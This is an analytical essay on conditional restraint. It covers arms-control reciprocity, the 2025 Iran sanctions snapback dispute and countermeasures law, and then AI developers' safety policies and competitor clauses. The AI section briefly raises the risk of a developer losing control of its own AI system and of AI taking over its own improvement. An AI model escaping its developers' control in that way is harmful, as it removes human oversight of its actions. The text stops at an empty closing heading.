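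Some of Bush's cuts required little sacrifice. The navy was already interested in removing nuclear Tomahawk missiles from its surface ships, and Bush's national security adviser privately called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". Defence Secretary Dick Cheney was less enthusiastic because he thought weapons based abroad were essential for reassuring allies. Bush's initiatives may have worked less by showing a willingness to make sacrifices than by inviting the other side to join in steps that both already found useful.

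### How far the advice goes

Bidgood and Revill use these two cases and the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 to advise governments that want a rival to reciprocate. They suggest that such governments act when both sides are at a similar stage of military modernisation, build on recent agreements, and choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. They also recommend discussing a step privately before announcing it, to build trust. Bidgood and Revill warn that three American and Soviet examples are too few for general conclusions.

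Their cases support the advice on timing better than the advice on reversibility. The 1985 and 1991 initiatives differed in almost every respect, so comparing them can't show that Gorbachev answered Bush because the cuts were hard to undo. The United States took the most drastic step of the three in 1969. Destroying its weapons helped persuade the Soviet Union to sign a treaty, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it. A party that makes its own restraint hard to reverse should check whether it can verify the rival's response.

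Bidgood and Revill expect few nuclear-armed states to reciprocate nuclear restraint at present, because these states are modernising their forces and some are enlarging them. They see better prospects in other fields, such as space. In 2022 the United States promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites, and the UN General Assembly took up the idea in a resolution the same year. Restraint may be useful for a time even if the rival does not reciprocate. Dmitry Stefanovich, who contributed to the same study, thinks that Russia's moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, which has since ended, somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe.

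### Whether rivals mirror American restraint

Sceptics think American restraint rarely changes what rivals do. *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) examines American nuclear policy since the late 1960s and finds "virtually no empirical evidence" that others reciprocate American restraint. It quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who said of Soviet spending, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

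Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, attributes rivals' failure to reciprocate restraint to their political aims. Before the First World War, Germany did not take up British proposals to slow naval construction because it wanted to challenge British power at sea. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, the Soviet Union greatly increased its number of nuclear warheads. China has expanded its arsenal since the end of the Cold War, although the United States stopped testing and delayed its own modernisation.

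Holmes (2009), in *Defense Games and Arms Races*, describes a war game run by a colleague at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. When the United States took its nuclear forces off alert in the game, three of the seven players put theirs on alert. The game is weak evidence because it shows only what invited experts thought governments would do.

The history is better evidence, and it is mixed. The Soviet Union reciprocated Bush's nuclear initiatives in October 1991, which contradicts the claim that rivals never do. Dodge objects that Russia didn't carry out its side. The United States cut its nuclear arsenal in Europe by 97% from its 1970s peak, while Russia kept almost every type of regional nuclear weapon and has since added new ones. Russia's stock of tactical weapons shrank greatly after 1991, but no treaty required this and nobody could verify the numbers. Bush's initiatives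 therefore drew a real but incomplete response and left Russia with a large advantage in tactical weapons.

The 1972 agreements are a poor test of unilateral restraint because they bound both sides. They also limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The Soviet build-up shows that a rival may use whatever room an agreement leaves it, which is a good argument for careful drafting.

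The sceptics leave out that, for 19 months, the United States did not match Soviet restraint on nuclear testing, because it had weapons to develop and doubted Soviet motives. A rival that doesn't reciprocate may therefore have ordinary reasons and not be planning to exploit anyone. American policy did later follow a Soviet example. Gorbachev declared a testing halt in October 1991, and Yeltsin extended it. This prompted members of Congress from both parties to propose an American halt, which became law a year later.

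Trachtenberg and colleagues accept that rivals pay attention to each other's weapons, but reject the idea that one side's restraint automatically produces restraint in the other. The evidence supports them on the second point. Osgood's plan doesn't depend on automatic reciprocation, however, since he expected some steps to go unanswered and told the side taking them to keep its means of retaliation. Kydd's model also allows for rivals that will never reciprocate.

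A party using such a plan still has to decide how to interpret a rival's failure to respond. Suppose it believes there is a one-in-three chance that its rival is trustworthy, and that a trustworthy rival would leave a step unanswered half the time, while an untrustworthy one would never answer. One unanswered step lowers the chance that the rival is trustworthy to 20%, and a second lowers it to 11%. The first is only modest evidence of bad intentions, but the case for further steps soon becomes weak.

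## Conditional restraint: triggers, deadlines and standby capacity

A party can announce in advance what will end its restraint. Its rival then knows the consequences of defecting, and the party doesn't have to start debating its response after the damage is done. The table lists the main designs for such *conditional restraint*, which parties can combine.

| Design | Loss it limits | How it can fail |
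|---|---|---|
| **A trigger that ends restraint if the rival defects** | Rounds of unanswered defection | False alarms, or a quarrel about who defected |
| **An expiry date** | The effort of repealing a ban | Cooperation weakens as the date approaches |
| **Permitted preparation short of use** | The restoration lag | The rival mistakes preparation for a plan to defect |
| **A proportionate response that the party can undo** | Lasting damage from retaliation | The response is too mild to deter, or part of it turns out to be permanent |

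### Choosing when to react

Suppose a party reviews its rival's conduct once a month, and each review has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If the party ends its restraint at the first alarm, it has a 46% chance of retaliating wrongly within a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Waiting for two alarms in a row reduces that chance to 2.6%.

Waiting for a second consecutive alarm delays the response to a real defection. If each review has an 80% chance of detecting the defection, the first alarm comes after 1.25 reviews on average, and two in a row take 2.8. If the party loses 1 point for each round of unanswered defection, it loses about 1.6 more points by waiting for the second alarm.

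The better rule depends on what follows a false alarm. Each round of mutual defection loses the party 2 points compared with mutual restraint. If the party thinks its rival has an even chance of defecting during the year, it should wait for the second alarm when reacting to a false one would lose it more than about 3.6 points. A breakdown that lasts one round loses only 2 points, so the party should react to the first alarm. A permanent breakdown loses 40 points at δ = 0.95, so the party should wait unless it is more than about 92% sure that the rival will defect. A party whose response is easy to undo can therefore use a much more sensitive trigger.

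Like tit-for-two-tats, the two-alarm rule lets a rival defect every other month without punishment. Counting any two alarms in the year would catch this pattern, but raises the chance of wrong retaliation to 12%. The 2.6% figure also assumes that false alarms are independent. If one false alarm makes another at the next review 50% likely, perhaps because both come from the same unreliable informant, the chance of two in a row within the year rises to about 14%, even if the average false-alarm rate stays at 5%. The second alarm should therefore come from a different source.

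A trigger tied to a public act avoids most of these problems. Virginia's voided amendment let the legislature redraw its map only if another state had redrawn its own mid-decade without a court order, which anyone could check. But Texas had already redrawn its map, so the clause could justify retaliation but no longer deter Texas. The trigger was also broad, because such a redraw in any state would have met it, even one by the party that controlled Virginia's legislature.

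### Who should judge

When the rival's conduct is less public, somebody has to decide whether it has broken the norm. The injured party can decide quickly, but it may be mistaken or looking for an excuse. AI developers face this difficulty if they tie their safeguards to what competitors do. A joint committee is slower, and the accused can block it if decisions need everyone's consent. Outside inspectors are more credible, but only if the accused lets them in.

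A sensible division is for inspectors to establish the facts and the injured party to choose the response, after giving the rival a short time to correct the problem. The best-known trigger in recent diplomacy let the accuser decide more than the response.

### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

Between 2006 and 2010, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. In 2015, Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The Council endorsed the deal unanimously in resolution 2231.

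Once the sanctions were lifted, any of the Council's five permanent members could veto new ones. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association explained in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* that the negotiators therefore wanted a veto-proof way to restore the sanctions. They reversed the question on which the Council votes to make this possible.

Under the UN (2015) text, any state in the Iran nuclear deal can notify the Security Council if it believes another has committed "significant non-performance". The Council then has 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it doesn't, the old sanctions return automatically, so a permanent member that makes the complaint can end the relief by vetoing the resolution. The process stops if the complaining state reports within the 30 days that the issue is resolved. The International Atomic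 Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear programmes, reports on Iran's compliance but does not decide whether the sanctions return.

The United States left the deal in 2018, although Iran was complying with it, and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. In 2020 the United States tried to use the snapback, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. The Council's president rejected the attempt because the United States had withdrawn.

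Britain, France and Germany (the E3) held back until 2025. That June, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. The E3's *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2025) says that in July they offered to extend the mechanism if Iran resumed negotiations, met its obligations to the inspectors and addressed concerns about its highly enriched uranium. On 28 August they judged that Iran had not done enough and notified the Council.

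Iran signed a new agreement with the IAEA on 9 September, but the E3 were not satisfied. Ten days later, according to the UN account of the meeting, the resolution to continue sanctions relief failed with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. Russia and China then proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same vote on 26 September. The E3 and their allies hold that the sanctions returned the following night.

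### The dispute over its validity

Russia, China and Iran say that the sanctions never returned and that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) sets out their case. The deal contains a dispute procedure that gives a joint commission 15 days, foreign ministers 15, an advisory board 15, and the commission another five to consider the board's opinion. The three countries argue that a state may go to the Security Council only after these steps.

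The E3 say they began this procedure in January 2020. Sedehi replies that the commission never met to discuss the complaint and that the later steps never took place. He adds that the E3 had once used the same argument against Iran, when Iran reduced its compliance without completing the procedure. The PIR Center's *JCPOA at a Deadlock* (2025) quotes a Chinese letter that blames the American withdrawal for leaving the commission unable to work.

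Britain replied that the resolution requires only a notification. The wording gives this view some support, since the Council only "encourages" states to use the deal's procedures but "decides" what follows a notification. But those procedures are part of an annex to the same resolution, and no court has ruled on how the annex affects the notification provision.

The three governments also argue that the E3 had lost the right to complain by complying with American sanctions and failing to deliver the trade that Iran was promised. This argument relies on what lawyers call the clean hands doctrine. Sedehi notes that the International Court of Justice has treated the doctrine with caution, and thinks the argument would be stronger if it rested on reciprocity and good faith.

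Iran had openly exceeded the limits for six years, so this was not a false alarm in the sense of the monthly reviews. Iran's representative nevertheless told the Council that Iran had not breached the deal, and China's representative said the American withdrawal had left Iran no choice. The dispute is over who defected first, and a trigger based only on Iran's conduct can't settle it.

Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they could obstruct enforcement. The committee that oversees the sanctions works by consensus, so any member can block its decisions. A year after the sanctions returned, the committee still had no chair and could not work, and Russia and China had rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026). On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an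 extension of the panel's mandate. Britain insists the sanctions still bind every UN member. France said it would study how to enforce them. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the Council, according to Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026).

The sanctions might have achieved little even with full enforcement. Davenport expected a small economic effect, because American sanctions had already ended most of the trade that the deal allowed. The veto-proof trigger therefore restored the legal measures, at least on the E3's reading, but restored much less of the pressure they had once produced.

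### What a deadline does

The E3 acted when they did partly because their power to restore the sanctions would have expired with the resolution. Davenport thought the Council was unlikely to put new pressure on Iran after that unless Iran clearly moved to build a weapon. The American representative pointed out that diplomacy could still remove the sanctions later. If the E3 could lift restored sanctions but could not regain the power to restore them, option value favoured acting. But Iran had threatened to respond by leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have been hard to undo, and this weakened the case for acting.

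The negotiators could have reduced this pressure by keeping the trigger available for some months after the other provisions expired, or for as long as the parties were negotiating over a complaint. Instead, the E3 had to decide within weeks of a war, when inspectors had no access to the most important sites.

If a ban has an expiry date, the people who want to keep it must win a vote, rather than the people who want the tactic back. An expiry date can also limit how long retaliation lasts, as with California's temporary map.

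Restraint tends to weaken as a known end date approaches, but the chance of renewal can prevent that weakening. With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.95, tit-for-tat deters a single defection in the last round before the date if the rival thinks renewal is at least 70% likely (0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 2/3). Parties that intend to renew an agreement should therefore say so early.

### Responses that a party can undo

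In international law, a *countermeasure* is a state's breach of its own obligation that the law excuses because another state broke an obligation first. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Article 49 allows countermeasures only to make the other state comply, not to punish it. The injured state may suspend its obligation only "for the time being" and must, as far as possible, do so in a way that lets it resume meeting that obligation. A UN draft commentary describes countermeasures as "essentially temporary measures" that lose their justification once they have achieved their aim.

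Article 51 adds that a countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury, taking into account how serious the breach was and which rights are at stake. A response is more likely to be proportionate if it concerns the same obligation as the breach or a closely related one, though it needn't copy the breach. When France stopped an American airline from changing to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, the United States moved to suspend some French flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators in 1978 did not find this clearly disproportionate.

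Each state judges for itself whether it has suffered a breach, but if it is wrong, its countermeasure is an unlawful act for which it is responsible. This gives a state a reason to check an apparent breach before it reacts, although few such disputes reach a court.

The law of countermeasures covers only breaches of legal obligations between countries, so it doesn't apply to a lawful congressional map in Texas. Its tests are still useful for judging political retaliation. California's map comes close to passing them because it expires and was meant to offset five Texas seats with five in California. Appointing a judge for life is a poor countermeasure because the judge will stay on the court even if the rival returns to restraint the following year.

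A response that only matches the injury deters less when some defections go undetected. If a tit-for-tat player detects only 80% of defections, a rival that defects once can expect to lose 2.4 points in the next round instead of 3, and the discount factor δ needed to deter it rises from 2/3 to 0.83. Punishing detected defections more harshly to make up for the missed ones would restore deterrence, but a response larger than the injury may fail the test of proportionality.

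Iran's conduct after 2019 shows how hard it can be to tell what a party can undo. Its government waited a year after the American withdrawal, then dropped the nuclear deal's limits in steps it described as reversible. It accumulated more uranium than the deal allowed, enriched it further, and ran more advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran could have diluted or exported the uranium and dismantled the machines. But its engineers had learned how to operate advanced centrifuges and enrich to 60%, and a new agreement could not remove those skills, which would probably take decades to fade.

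Meanwhile, inspectors lost knowledge of the programme. France told the Council that Iran's restrictions had broken the IAEA's continuous record of large parts of it. Inspectors who return can count what they find, but they may never establish everything that happened while they were away. A party that wants to be able to reverse its retaliation should therefore avoid steps that teach it something new or prevent others from checking. For Iran, storing more uranium from old machines would have been easier to undo than developing new ones.

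### Staying ready without alarming the rival

Permitted preparation shortens the restoration lag, as American test readiness was meant to do. In the earlier example with four rounds of restraint, removing a four-round lag reduced the loss if restraint failed from 10.7 points to 8.3. If the party thinks failure has a 50% chance, the expected reduction is 1.2 points, so readiness is worthwhile only if it uses up no more than about 0.3 points a round during those four rounds.

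The larger danger is that preparation can look threatening to the other side. Before Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% needed for weapons. Iran has always said that its programme is peaceful, but Davenport wrote that its breaches had brought it technically to the threshold of nuclear weapons. The stock may have given Iran a way to build a bomb quickly, but it also gave Israel and the United States a reason to strike first.

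An agreement can reduce that danger by limiting preparation and opening it to inspection. For example, a party might keep trained staff and tested plans but no stock of finished weapons. The limit should give the rival enough warning to respond if the party starts moving from preparation to use. If both parties can resume within a week, they have little time to check whether an alarm is false, so a somewhat longer delay on both sides may make restraint safer.

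### Taking the tactic away from both sides

Rivals can agree on a rule that denies the tactic to both of them, rather than deciding when to retaliate. Pozen (2019), in *Hardball and/as Anti-Hardball*, calls such rules *anti-hardball*, meaning measures that make constitutional hardball by either side less likely. He suggests looking for rules that both parties would choose behind a veil of ignorance (without knowing which of them would be in power). His first example is handing redistricting to a neutral commission.

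For the Supreme Court, he favours appointing a new justice every two years to an active term of 18 years. Every president would then fill two seats in a four-year term, and justices could no longer time their retirement to suit a party. An 18-year seat is worth 12.1 points on the earlier scale, compared with 15.7 for a 30-year seat, so the stakes of each appointment would fall only moderately. A hostile Senate could still refuse to confirm anyone unless the reform also addressed that.

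One objection is that a party in power has no reason to agree to a reform if it expects to stay there. Suppose that without the reform, the party in power always uses the tactic and gets 5, while its opponent can't respond and gets 0. With the reform, each gets 3. A party then prefers the reform only if it expects to be in power less than 60% of the time.

Pozen accepts this objection and concludes that hardball, or at least a credible threat of it, may be the only way to get an anti-hardball rule. He thinks Republicans might become interested in 18-year terms if Democrats seemed about to win power and add justices to the court. In the example, even a party certain to stay in power would prefer the reform if it thought using the tactic was more than 50% likely to lead to mutual defection, which is worth only 1 point to it.

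Pozen warns that a party making such a threat may lose leverage by admitting that it wants only a compromise, and he considers adding justices dangerous whatever the reason. Some reforms also favor one side. He expected Republicans to fight easier voting, however neutral the principle, because he thought it would benefit Democrats for a while.

A state redistricting commission restrains only the party that would otherwise draw that state's map. California's commission restrained Democrats while Republicans in Texas could still draw maps in their own favor, so a reform that was neutral within California was unilateral restraint in the contest for the House. A federal law could bind both parties, and Pozen thinks the Constitution gives Congress broad power to pass one. Congress could also delay the law's start until after the next census, when neither party can be sure which of them it will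 hurt.

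## Competitor clauses in AI developers' safety policies

AI developers also practise conditional restraint, mostly under rules they write for themselves. A *frontier safety policy* is a developer's published set of rules on which safeguards its most advanced models need once they have certain capabilities. For example, once a model could help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, the policy may require filters that block dangerous answers. It may also require stronger protection for the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the filters.

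The norm is that developers have safeguards ready before a dangerous model is ready. A developer defects by training or releasing such a model without safeguards comparable to those of its rivals. Safeguards take time and staff, so a careful developer may fall behind less careful rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written *competitor clauses*, which let them change their safeguards in response to what other developers do. Each company decides for itself whether its rivals have defected, often with little evidence, because much of what rivals do is secret.

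### From an emergency exception to a general one

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Laws in California, New York and the European Union build on these frameworks.

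The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and more capable models needed a higher level. Its central promise, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was that Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements.

Under the 2023 text, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards would not have fit that description.

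Version 2, of October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to a risk that already existed. If Anthropic used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

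This exception was in a footnote. The first page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025) still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only that page would have thought the commitment unconditional, and much of the later quarrel comes from this mismatch between the first page and the footnote.

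Anthropic could also relax a requirement without using the exception. The same version narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The previous text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections into force the same month.

### Starting low instead of high

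Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises unconditionally to maintain its ASL-3 protections. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights, which the old policy required at a later level, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

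An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out how the company will respond to competitors. The table summarises the appendix in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. A "highly capable" model is, roughly, one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one** | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
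| **Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument** | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying as needed |
| **Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost** | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals did not match them. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

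If developers could all see what the others were doing, the two rules would often lead to the same result, but they differ when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that rivals have strong safeguards half the time, and that Anthropic can find out for certain only 40% of the time. If Anthropic starts with high safeguards and lowers them only on proof that rivals are careless, they stay high 80% of the time, compared with 20% if it starts low and raises them only on proof that rivals are careful.

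The second commitment in the table is even harder to trigger because the evidence must cover every relevant competitor. With four competitors and an 80% chance of strong evidence about each, the commitment would apply only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A single secretive rival is enough to keep it from applying.

The baseline also matters when several developers follow the same rule. Two tit-for-tat players would defect forever if both began by defecting, although each would cooperate as soon as the other did. Developers that all start with weak safeguards and wait for the others could get stuck in the same way. Version 3 makes this less likely because its unconditional safeguards keep the starting point well above zero, and its third commitment lets one developer's improvement spread without proof about all the others.

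Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, and version 3.1 added that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. Two of the revisions clarified the threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 defined it as compressing two years of AI progress into one. This could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 specified progress. Version 3.4 added that the threshold isn't met if AI merely makes up for a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", which is a weakness in any trigger for beginning or ending restraint.

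### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, kept a high starting point. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), models with "High" capability in areas such as biology or hacking need safeguards before release, and "Critical" models also need them during development. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It sets four conditions:

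1. It must first confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has actually changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

OpenAI's clause applies only when a rival releases a model, which outsiders can observe, whereas version 2 of Anthropic's policy also covered a rival that was on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI therefore has less room to act on a rumour, but its clause doesn't cover a rival that trains a dangerous model carelessly and uses it only in-house.

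The third condition is reasonable for some dangers but not for others. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one unprotected model, so a second one may add little risk. But each careless developer adds a separate chance of an accident in which it loses control of its own system. If that chance is 2% a year for each developer, five careless developers create a 9.6% yearly risk of at least one such accident, though each could say that its own contribution was small.

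The fourth condition protects well against a downward spiral. If every developer had to keep stronger safeguards than the rival it was responding to, none could use the clause to undercut another. But safeguards can't be ranked on a single scale, and the company using the clause would judge how its own compared. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a team of the company's own safety leaders, reviews safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, so the clause may not survive in this form.

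### The case against pledging alone

Anthropic says it changed its baseline in response to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

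This argument includes both claims in the charge of unilateral disarmament. The first is that restraint leaves the company and the world worse off while it lasts. The second is that the company can't easily regain the market position it loses, even though it would still know how to train models after a pause.

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3. He had helped develop the general idea of such policies in 2023 but joined Anthropic full-time only in 2025, after it had made its original promise. He says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards and to give governments something to copy. His case against the old version relies heavily on how it worked in practice.

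Karnofsky thought the promise worked well when the target was ambitious but achievable. ASL-3 called for the company to make certain filters very hard to trick, and many teams with other priorities cooperated because the policy required it. But most people took the next levels to require protection against state-backed thieves, and he saw no way to achieve that in the time available without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

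A rule with such drastic consequences gives a company a reason to conclude that its models haven't reached the threshold. There is some evidence that this was a problem. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. An honest assessor making such judgements would feel pressure to find the model below the threshold, even if nobody asked for that result.

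Karnofsky also doubts that there is a clear point at which a model becomes dangerous. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, and after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk those protections addressed was either high or low. A company that paused on such evidence would convince few people. He expects that it would look alarmist and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He thinks some pauses would be justified but doesn't trust himself to define them in advance.

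He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma because some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma also sees a rival's restraint as an opportunity, since the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (T) is greater than the payoff for mutual cooperation (R). His point is stronger if those companies would rather race than have everyone hold back, or if they care little about later rounds. In either case, no pledge from Anthropic would persuade them to hold back.

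His account of the old incentives is persuasive, but it shows only that Anthropic had promised something it couldn't deliver, which is a narrower conclusion than the one the company drew. A smaller binding promise might have had the good effects of ASL-3 without the bad effects of the higher levels. Williams and Freund suggest two such promises: to maintain a minimum level of staffing or investment for safety goals, and to require board approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

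Some critics argue that Karnofsky judges the pledge at the wrong moment. A threat of nuclear retaliation can prevent an attack even though carrying it out would help nobody, and similarly, a firm pledge might have prevented the race that now makes pausing look unwise. The analogy only partly fits, because fear of retaliation gives a rival a reason to hold back, while a rival that expects Anthropic to pause regardless has more to gain by going ahead. The argument works better for a pledge to hold back only as long as rivals do, or for one that gets governments involved.

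In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), relies on a different way of influencing rivals, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely.

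His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he has an obvious interest in concluding that Anthropic should stay in front. The mechanism is plausible for practices that rivals can easily copy. A long pause would set a company back far more than a new kind of safety report would, and losing a few recruits would hardly persuade a rival to pause too.

### The charge of a broken promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. The image comes from Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Habryka says some employees also told him the company was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models against hackers working for a state.

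Habryka also has written evidence. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and scolded him for not having read them. After version 3 appeared, Hubinger said he had only been describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change. The original text did allow revisions. Habryka answers that Anthropic's employees often dismissed people who predicted this revision, and that the company benefited because the apparent promise made working there more acceptable to people worried about AI.

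Habryka doesn't want Anthropic to return to the old policy. He thinks the policy was unworkable, the company should never have published it, and abandoning it was right. But he argues that a party that breaks a promise should answer for it, even when breaking it is the best remaining choice.

Mowshowitz agrees on both points and credits the company for announcing the change before it had to act on it, because he writes that admitting the truth early is better than quietly breaking a commitment later. But he thinks people made important decisions because of the promise, and that the change makes it harder for AI companies to trust each other and for governments to trust them. He also sees a pattern, since many people had earlier believed Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did.

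He says that if the commitment depended on what rivals did, Anthropic should have said so from the start. This would have avoided the accusation and given rivals a better reason to join, because each would have known that its own refusal might end the restraint. Version 2 had a footnote close to this, but he reads it as a provision for emergencies. In version 3, Anthropic is willing to be the first to pass a threshold, before any other developer has created the risk. He promises to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time and significantly harms its own interests by doing so.

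Anthropic called its safety policy a public commitment, and its senior staff defended it as one. That encouraged people to rely on it, whatever a footnote says, so the defence that Anthropic never promised anything is weak. But breaking the promise doesn't by itself show that the company acted recklessly. By its own account, Anthropic withdrew the pledge before the situation it covered had arisen, and it kept its existing safeguards.

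Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3 and became more positive. They think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since doing so would have caused a scandal under the old policy. They worry less about this than others do because they had never thought a pause likely. They also worry that companies that copied the original policy will now weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

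They think the company had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote, which would have rewarded it for claiming that its contribution to the risk was small. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and added new measures. They prefer the third, partly because version 3 requires regular Risk Reports that also cover models Anthropic uses internally. But these reports depend heavily on the company's assessment of itself, and in early 2026 outside review was mandatory only in narrow circumstances.

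They also told Anthropic that if only regulation can solve a collective action problem, a company that cites the problem should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei's November essay goes some way towards this by proposing legislation on five principles, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Such a law would bind his rivals too, so Anthropic wouldn't have to hold back alone.

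### Belief in the next pledge

Anthropic could quickly restore the old wording of its policy, but people would not trust it as much as they did before. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that a developer keeps its promises even when they are burdensome. Suppose also that such a developer withdraws a pledge 10% of the time, for good reasons, while other developers do so 80% of the time. After one withdrawal, the observer's estimate falls from 70% to 23%.

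The developer can win back trust by keeping a later pledge when doing so requires a sacrifice. On the same assumptions, one such case raises the observer's estimate to 57% and a second to 86%. But these cases are rare. Anthropic's original pledge stood for 29 months without being tested, and keeping a promise that requires no sacrifice is no evidence of the developer's character. Restoring credibility may therefore take years, even if the new pledge is sincere.

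Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said he did not feel betrayed because he had never believed in the policy. Anthropic lost the most trust among people who had taken it at its word, including some of those it most wants to hire. This is a problem for Amodei's Race to the Top, because a recruit who chooses Anthropic for a responsible practice has to believe that the practice will last.

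Harsher criticism wouldn't necessarily make future promises more reliable. In Fearon's terms, a pledge ties a company's hands only if someone will punish it for breaking the pledge. But if companies are punished as much for withdrawing a pledge openly as for breaking it secretly, they will prefer to break it secretly, or make no pledge. Mowshowitz praises the company's honesty but still holds it responsible, which gives companies a better incentive.

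Because a withdrawn promise is hard to restore, Anthropic had a reason to keep the old one until it was about to have to pause, and rewrite it then. Karnofsky concedes that drafting the new policy and holding it back wouldn't obviously have been wrong. But he objects that the old policy was doing harm every day, because safety teams had to choose between preparing for targets they couldn't reach and doing more useful work. Waiting therefore took continuing effort, much like keeping a nuclear test site ready, and people outside the company can't easily judge how much.

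### The threshold of November 2026

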